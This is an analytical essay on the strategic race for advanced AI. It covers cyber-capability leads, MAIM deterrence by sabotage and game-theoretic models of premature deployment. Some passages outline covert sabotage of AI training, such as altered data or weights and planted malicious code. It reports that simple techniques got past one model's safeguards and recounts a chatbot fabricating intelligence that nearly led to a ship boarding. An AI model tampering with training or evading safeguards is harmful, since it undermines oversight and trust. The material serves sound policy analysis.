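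It is harder to say what would happen if a cyberattack ruined a nuclear power's economy. Fearon argues that a state can answer any threat to its vital interests with a nuclear threat of its own. That is plausible if the attack shuts down the whole electricity grid in winter, but less so if the leader steals some designs one month and disrupts a port the next, since no single step would justify a nuclear war. "Subnuclear dominance" is therefore more plausible than a strategic monopoly, and it may be enough to make a follower fear for its future.

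### The test of a usable lead

A lead in AI is usable only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to convert it into a working capability. A leader that is six months ahead can prepare a cyber operation that takes three months, with three months to spare. But if it needs three years to build a new missile defence, its rival will have matched its present AI two and a half years before the defence is ready.

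Faster research shortens both lead time and conversion time, but by different amounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cyber operation takes two months of research and one month of work inside the target's networks, while the missile defence takes one year of research and two years of construction and testing. If only research became four times as fast, the cyber operation would take one and a half months instead of three, and the missile defence would take 27 months instead of 36.

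| Research speed | Lead time now | Cyber operation takes | Missile defence takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 3 months | 36 months |
| Four times as fast for both sides | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 27 months |
| Four times as fast for the leader only | 6 months, then growing | 1.5 months | 27 months |

If both sides speed up, the leader loses its three spare months, because the rival catches up in a quarter of the time while the work inside the target's networks takes as long as before. The leader is still far from being able to finish the missile defence before the rival catches up. However fast the research becomes, the project still takes two years unless AI also speeds up construction and testing, which Aschenbrenner expects to happen through robot factories.

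If only the leader speeds up, the rival still needs six months to match the leader's present model, but the leader keeps improving. After 27 months, the leader will have done 108 months' worth of research at the old pace and the rival only 27, so the gap will have grown from six months of such research to 87. A lead that fails the test today can therefore pass it later if it keeps widening, as the dominance doctrine predicts. The outcome depends mainly on whether followers can speed up too, by copying methods or using models of their own that are nearly as good.

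Passing the test also doesn't guarantee success, because the rival can close the window without catching up. For example, it can hang nets over roads to stop drones without having the best AI. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Both can be slow. Armed forces have to test a new system and change their doctrine before they can rely on it, and the Soviet Union took more than fifteen years to protect its forces from American bombers.

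The cyber operation passes the test in the first row, but its results may not last. If engineers can restore the network in a week, the leader would have only that week to take some further action that secures a permanent gain. Preparing that action would add to conversion time.

### How far behind the followers are

The best recent measurements of lead time are of cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones released earlier. Through most of 2025 the open models were six to ten months behind, but by June 2026 the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months.

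The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber capabilities, and about six months behind overall.

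Followers' models can also be cheaper to run. An attempt at the simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A state or criminal group six months behind may be able to run more attacks than the leader for the same money.

A short lag on one model doesn't guarantee a short lag on the next. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, but it got the low cyberattack score that Shen reported in July.

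A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and software results from the research group METR implied 4.2. A follower six months behind can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's if the doubling time is eight months, but only about 40 per cent as long if it is 4.7. A follower can therefore fall further behind in ability even if its lag in months shrinks.

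Imitation may explain some of the catching up. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had not proved it, and Zhipu AI did not respond to Axios. Employees who change jobs also take ideas with them. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* attributes much of the similarity between leading laboratories to such leaks and expects leads to grow if governments start treating AI research as a national secret. If so, today's short gaps may not predict the gaps in a more secretive race.

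### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a lead in cyber capability, which the company chose to use for defence. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An organisation that kept such flaws secret could have used them to attack almost anyone.

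Anthropic gave access to the Linux Foundation and to companies that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

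The partners found flaws much faster than before. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was a harder problem. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, but they had patched only 75, or 14 per cent. Some of the delay was normal, since the industry usually allows 90 days before disclosure. But security experts first had to confirm that each flaw was real, a serious one took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Users then had to install the updates. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but people still did most of the repairs, so conversion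 time fell much less than discovery time.

Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI was very short. AISI dates both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite on every attempt under a compute limit, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview remained ahead on simulated networks. It completed the 32-step attack in six out of ten attempts, compared with three out of ten for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second simulation. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results provide little evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded military network.

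Models that anyone could download took longer to catch up. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. On 14 August Zhipu AI said it would hold back the files for its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

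Defenders therefore had between four and six months before a roughly comparable model was openly available. They may have had longer, because GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview without fully matching it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu AI, so it had a reason to stress the danger of a rival's weakly protected model.

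The length of the lead in this case depended on the rival. Three months of preparation would have outlasted the lead over OpenAI, but would have ended before the same abilities spread to anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3. Anthropic also followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 and then 5.1, which it again offered only to organisations it had vetted.

A government can also stop a company from using its lead. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

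## Would a rival attack an AI programme to stop it pulling ahead?

A state that is falling behind in AI could try to slow the leader down instead of catching up. Ruining a training run would cost far less than a war. There is no public evidence that any government has attacked another's AI programme for this reason. Forecasts therefore rest on arguments about what each side would believe and risk, and on the record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

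### From espionage to missiles

The best-known account of such attacks is MAIM, the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues for deterrence by sabotage. Their plan begins with espionage, because a saboteur has to know what to target. They think one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

The next option is covert sabotage. A planted or blackmailed employee could alter the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers could make chips fail more often, or subtly degrade training so that the developer gets a disappointing model without knowing why. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges until its discovery in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

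If stealth failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then physically strike data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

### Why the threat might be enough

A government has little reason to start a project that it expects rivals to wreck before completion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a motive to wreck the leading state's AI project whatever they thought of that state's intentions. If the state kept control of a superintelligence, it could dictate terms to everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.

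Protecting an AI project from attack would be difficult. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They want governments to make this standoff more stable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with theirs when they limited missile defences in 1972. Governments could build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear which actions would provoke which response. The standoff would last only until states had worked out how to inspect one another's projects.

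MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, to stop something the other side may regard as ordinary business. The closest nuclear precedents for such a preventive attack are the raids on reactors and enrichment plants. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two ideas that nobody carried out, Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the American plans against China's nuclear programme. In one respect, though, a MAIM threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a government can sabotage a computer system without inviting its own destruction.

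### The critics

The proposal soon drew criticism. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND responded in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described changes that deterrence would require in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney stated their conclusion in the title of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

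Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later collected the strongest points on both sides, including the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney reduces MAIM to a chain of three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it attacks American AI development to prevent this, and that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He makes China the attacker for simplicity, but notes that Russia may have a stronger motive because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

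### Would the follower expect to lose everything?

Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent. He counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Chinese leaders might expect such a loss if they thought automated research would turn a small American lead into an overwhelming one.

China's leaders might also doubt that they need to attack. China would still have nuclear weapons, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable all of them. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than influential Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be caught by surprise before it has had a chance to deter anyone.

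The recent gap between American and Chinese models is another reason China might not attack, since a follower only a few months behind may expect to copy or steal each advance. But a small gap also makes sabotage more useful. Delaney counts an attack as serious if it delays American development by at least six months, which is close to the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured. An attack on that scale might let China catch up. A steady lag of a few months is therefore a weak reason to attack, but it becomes a much stronger one if Chinese leaders expect the lag to grow.

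### Could it see the threshold coming?

China can watch data centres from space, and Delaney doubts that American companies can keep their technical progress secret from Chinese intelligence. Predicting how a model's successors will affect the balance of power is still much harder than knowing what the model can do today.

Whether China would attack also depends on how fast AI progresses. China might notice too late if AI improved itself within days, while over decades the United States might never get far enough ahead to justify an attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China both the time and the reason to act.

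A rival would still have to decide when to attack. AI research becomes automated by degrees, without a distinct event like a nuclear explosion. The United States could add computing power and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. Delaney reports one reply, that a vague threat can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The analogy supports MAIM less than it seems to, because a pilot knows where the border is, and AI development has no line that clear.

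Another reply is that the attacker can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating. This works only if the victim realises it has been attacked. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives hackers cover. But a developer who blames a failed run on bad luck has received no warning. A government could also blame a rival for an accidental failure.

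To make an open threat of cyberattack believable, a state may have to reveal something about how it would get in, and the target can then fix the vulnerability.

### Could it do lasting damage?

The computing power used for frontier AI is concentrated in a few large sites, which makes it vulnerable. Delaney adds that China could plant malicious code in American models, or just claim to have. Commanders might then refuse to trust those models with military work, so the United States would gain less from its lead even if training had gone perfectly.

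A developer can keep copies of its model files in several places and spread training across many sites. Its researchers would also still know how to build the model after an attack. Iran soon replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges that Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed. American intelligence estimated that even the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon by only months. A delay of months would matter more in AI, where the leader may be only a few months ahead of its closest rival, but the attacker would probably have to attack repeatedly.

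Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop an AI programme from pulling ahead, and cite conflicting views from Abecassis, the RAND critics and the MAIM paper. Cyberattacks may also become less effective as AI improves, because a leading developer could use its models to find and fix flaws in its own systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. A rival that expected to lose its access to those systems would have a reason to attack early.

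### Would it accept the risk of war?

Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that China would act if it expected to be disempowered. His list of possible actions goes further than the MAIM paper's. It includes hiring American criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy its electronics. He thinks each step up the list is much less likely than the one before.

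Missile strikes would be very dangerous. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland were built for nuclear warheads, so officers watching a launch might mistake it for a nuclear attack.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney here, and a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence* (2025). But they think either government would be more likely to risk war once the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

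A rival would more readily consider an attack if the two sides were already in conflict. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

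The American response is just as uncertain. Delaney thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down, because voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI development at the same time. But American leaders might think that giving in would look weak, or assume that Beijing was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

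### Multiplying the odds

If all three estimates are right and the claims are largely independent, the chance that MAIM slows AI development as predicted is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney offers the estimates as personal judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent. The claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

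On the same numbers, there is a 42 per cent chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay. In two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down, so the chance of both happening is about 17 per cent. That need not mean war, but it is a large risk for a policy meant to provide stability.

Delaney separates the question of whether MAIM will happen from whether it should, because someone can doubt that it will happen and still want it to, or expect it and be appalled. Someone who thinks superintelligence can't be made safe without a long pause may accept some sabotage to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war more than misaligned AI will not. Whether to support MAIM also affects computer security, because a supporter has a reason to leave AI companies somewhat vulnerable to foreign spies, so that a worried rival can inspect or sabotage a project without resorting to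 missiles.

Espionage and quiet sabotage are much more plausible than strikes on data centres, since states already hack one another routinely. They are also the measures a determined leader could survive most easily.

### When the pressure is highest

A made-up calculation shows how a follower might weigh an attack. Suppose its present position is worth 1 to it, while domination by the leader and a ruinous war are both worth 0. It thinks the chance of domination is s if it does nothing. An attack would remove that danger with probability q, but would start a ruinous war with probability w. Waiting is worth 1 − s and attacking is worth (1 − w)(1 − s + sq), so the follower attacks if

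w < sq/(1 − s + sq)

| Chance of domination if it waits (s) | Chance that an attack works (q) | Highest risk of ruinous war it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 50% | 54% |

The result depends heavily on treating domination as no better than a ruinous war. If the follower would lose only half of what it has by being dominated, the figure in the last row falls from 54 to 21 per cent. Even so, a government convinced it will be dominated may accept risks that would seem insane to one that thinks domination unlikely.

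A rival is under the most pressure to attack when it expects the leader to pull ahead soon and can still prevent it. The early months of automated AI research could meet both conditions. Before then, the rival has little evidence of danger, and by later on the leader may have copied its models to many sites or become able to defend them.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals can work this out too, and they have reason to attack before the race is over. An American official who doubts that such an advantage is possible has less to fear from a Chinese attack, but also much less reason to race. They conclude that both governments would do better to hold back if each could be sure the other was doing the same.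 Hendrycks and his co-authors accept much of this reasoning but rely on the threat of attack to produce restraint.

### Should leaders know more?

A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues make this point about politicians generally. Politicians' disbelief may reduce the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

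If an attack had an even chance of working, a briefing that raised a leader's estimate of the chance of domination from 10 to 70 per cent would, in the calculation above, raise the risk of ruinous war the leader would accept from 5 to 54 per cent. Delaney recommends making China more aware of the risks of racing, but he addresses this advice only to readers who prefer MAIM to an unopposed American race. Raising the first probability in his estimate from 70 to 90 per cent would raise the chance of MAIM from 25 to 32 per cent.

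What a country's leaders learn about AI matters as much as how much they learn. If Chinese officials hear mainly that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, they have reason to race and to sabotage American projects. If they hear that nobody may be able to control it, they may still want to stop American projects, but they also have reason to stop their own. The second message leaves more room for a bargain. President Trump has been spreading the first with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

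It is probably too late to rely on leaders not knowing about the danger. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that by September 2026, politicians in many countries were "transfixed" by the question of whether rogue AI would end humanity. Leaders who first learn about the danger during a crisis will also have less time to think about it.

### The case for getting there faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks faster progress could make an attack less likely. In her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *Racing Toward Clarity*, she argues that the danger is greatest in the years before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what those rivals would fight over. She compares this period to the years from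 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty and leave less time for mistakes.

Kreps assumes that rivals can see some of each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She also expects that a government considering a blockade could use AGI to simulate how the other side would interpret the move, and that rival governments using similar simulations might come to share some expectations about what would lead to war.

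She put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to his forecast, so the ambiguous period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

Openness removes the need to attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, but speed strengthens the motive for a preventive attack because power shifts faster. Kreps's argument is therefore persuasive about wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but not about wars started by a follower that understands it is falling behind and won't accept it. A fast race may also reduce openness, since Kreps accepts that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't.

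Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A follower might attack because it fears that AI will make a disarming first strike possible, even if no AI could.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 the American military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report produced with an AI chatbot. The episode is evidence of how one nuclear power can misread another when its analysts rely on AI, although nobody involved was trying to attack a rival's AI programme or stop it from advancing.

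A US military intelligence report that circulated during the war with Iran wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made it look like normal analysis.

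Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked at the intelligence behind the operation and called it off. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all four of CNN's sources were anonymous, and Schuler reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

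Biddle goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required a long series of further mistakes. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight.

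The 2026 case is still worrying because the error spread so quickly. Kreps had warned that a rare AI error could cause escalation if people trusted it and let it compound through several steps of a decision. Here the chatbot made the error, the second use of AI made it look credible, and commanders acted on it. According to Schuler, CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking the results.

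Officials caught this mistake by rechecking the evidence about a single ship. They would have had no cargo to inspect if they had received a similar report that a Chinese laboratory's AI had begun to improve itself.

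## Does the race push developers to deploy too early?

A government or company that fears falling behind can respond by releasing an AI system before it has finished testing it, or by letting the system run networks, weapons or further AI research before anyone knows whether it is safe. Fear of the other side drives this decision much as it drives a first strike. But an attacker suffers from a first strike only if the victim retaliates, while a superintelligence that escapes control would harm its builders along with everyone else. Holding back offers a developer little protection, since a rival's mistake would be just as deadly as its own.

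Brundage warned in 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the race was driving developers to cut corners. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students ask "Why are we still building this?" once they grasp the danger. Game theorists have tried to answer that question with formal models.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first well-known model of this race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's level of safety sets the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also grow when teams know how far along the others are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it must drop to catch up. In this model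 a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy, an assumption that later authors removed.

### When fear of disaster is enough

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

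A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. If the gain is less than c, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to.

Suppose A is 12, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 2 before accounting for risk. The table shows what a country gets.

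| Shared cost (c) | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

When c is 1, a country gains by breaking a joint restraint, so both accelerate and each gets 6 instead of 7. When c is 3, a country loses by breaking it, so restraint can last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, because it gets 4 rather than 2. This remains true however large c becomes, since both countries lose the full c once either accelerates.

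In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first row of the table and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, restraint lasts only if holding back together earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn each country at least 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Customers also tend to reward the faster developer, so earnings before AGI arrives probably favour acceleration.

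### When fear drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first circulated in December 2025, assumes that the race is already under way. A player can deploy AGI now, at a cost I, or let its rival deploy first. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and the follower gets a share S of that value. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. Deploying first is worth

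(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and following is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. A player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. It expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is usually far higher. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a loss.

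For example, suppose I = 1, D = 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and the follower gets nothing. Players deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, but the first mover breaks even only when it is worth 26.25. If D rises to 1,000, the break-even value rises to about 251, but players still deploy at 1.25.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. The contrast is too simple, since a state in Schelling's model may be attacked while it waits. But it helps explain why a fear that made leaders cautious in nuclear crises might not do the same in an AI race.

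The result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival might wait too, or would use the time for safety research, waiting reduces the chance of ruin, so D no longer cancels.

But D makes a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's hurry to deploy. In the example, a developer that rates its own system 80 per cent safe and its rival's 75 per cent gains 5 by deploying first, which is more than the cost of 1. It would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A limited disaster that frightened such people might therefore make them deploy sooner.

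### Sharing the prize

Players in Tan's model have less reason to hurry if the follower gets part of the prize. The table uses the same figures as before.

| Follower's share | Players deploy when AGI is worth | First mover breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 32.8 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 48.8% | 51.25 | 51.25 |

The suicide region disappears only when the follower gets almost half of the benefits. Tan's formula for the necessary share is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which approaches one half as D grows. A winner that offered the follower a fifth would therefore change very little.

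A promise to share also runs into the commitment problem, because nobody could make a dominant winner keep it. An article in Lawfare suggests that the two superpowers cooperate to obtain transformative AI at about the same time, so that neither has to rely on the other's generosity. Tan also considers a penalty on the first mover alone, such as a deposit it forfeits by deploying an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice D to close the gap completely, and no one could post that much when the possible harm is the end of the world. A smaller deposit would still make players wait longer.

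Verification alone works less well. The leader can be careful while monitoring shows that its rival is years away, but once monitoring shows that the leader has nearly finished, the follower may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan argues this in words rather than equations, which cover only a single decision to deploy, but it fits the earlier finding that teams may cut corners when they know too much about each other's progress. Tan recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

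### How the size of the lead matters

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that one state starts ahead. Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses progresses more slowly but may still win, and if it does, its system is safe.

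Three numbers determine what a state does. C is how bad a catastrophe would be, with a safe win counting as 1. W is the part of the prize that the loser misses, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. P is the state's chance of winning if both sides are equally cautious, which rises with its lead. If the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues reduce to two conditions:

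- A state keeps to a joint pause if C is at least 5.18 × W × (1 − P) − 1.
- It pauses even while its rival races if C is at least 19.73 × W × (1 − P) − 1.

When the states are equal and W is 1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. The table adds two cases in which one state leads. Racing adds 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead, so a follower that is 0.1 behind can draw ahead by cutting corners.

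| Lead | Leader's chance if both are equally cautious | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony, in the order of the columns. "Preemption" here means racing, not attacking. Subversion happens because a leader with a comfortable lead can be careful, and its follower can exploit that. With a lead of 0.2, the follower has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but a 38 per cent chance if only the follower races.

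Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. The Lawfare article seems to take the opposite view, that a truce makes more sense the closer the race. The table supports both. Between equals, a joint pause can hold at a lower C than in either of the other rows, but mutual racing can also persist at a much higher C. An agreement would therefore decide the outcome over the widest range of C when the rivals are close.

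Doubt about what superintelligence requires also makes a joint pause easier to reach. If two equal states are half as sure of those requirements, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The model has only one round, so it can't show whether the pause would last as that doubt disappeared.

### Adding the option to strike

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race in which the rivals can also attack each other. In his simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. He then adds three features, each of which makes the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike.

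The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that it can do so here if AGI is far enough away. One possible reason for the difference is that a wonder weapon or a successful strike could leave the victim unable to punish anyone. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's work once he includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. The threat of a strike may also encourage early deployment, since a state that expects sabotage has a reason to finish before it happens.

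### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a player that holds back alone reduces the danger. In Tan's model, it does not. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint reduces the danger only if the other country holds back too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint helps a little whether or not the rival holds back. Between equals, a state that pauses while its rival races cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12, because it might still win with a safe system, but its own chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 18. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is far worse than losing, which is why the threshold is as high as 8.9.

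The threshold also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the threshold for a joint pause between equals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, even though racing would then also bring less speed. Someone who thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than winning is good will easily meet either threshold, but a leader who dismisses the danger as science fiction will meet neither.

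In all three models, developers have less reason to deploy early when winning is worth less or the loser keeps more. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, raising the loser's payoff from 2 to 8 is enough to make joint restraint stable when c is 1. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser keeps 70 per cent of the prize, equally matched developers will keep to a joint pause even if a catastrophe is no worse for them than getting nothing. The earlier doubts about decisive advantage matter here because, if nuclear weapons would protect a state from domination even after it lost an AI race, they also give it less reason to deploy something dangerous to win.

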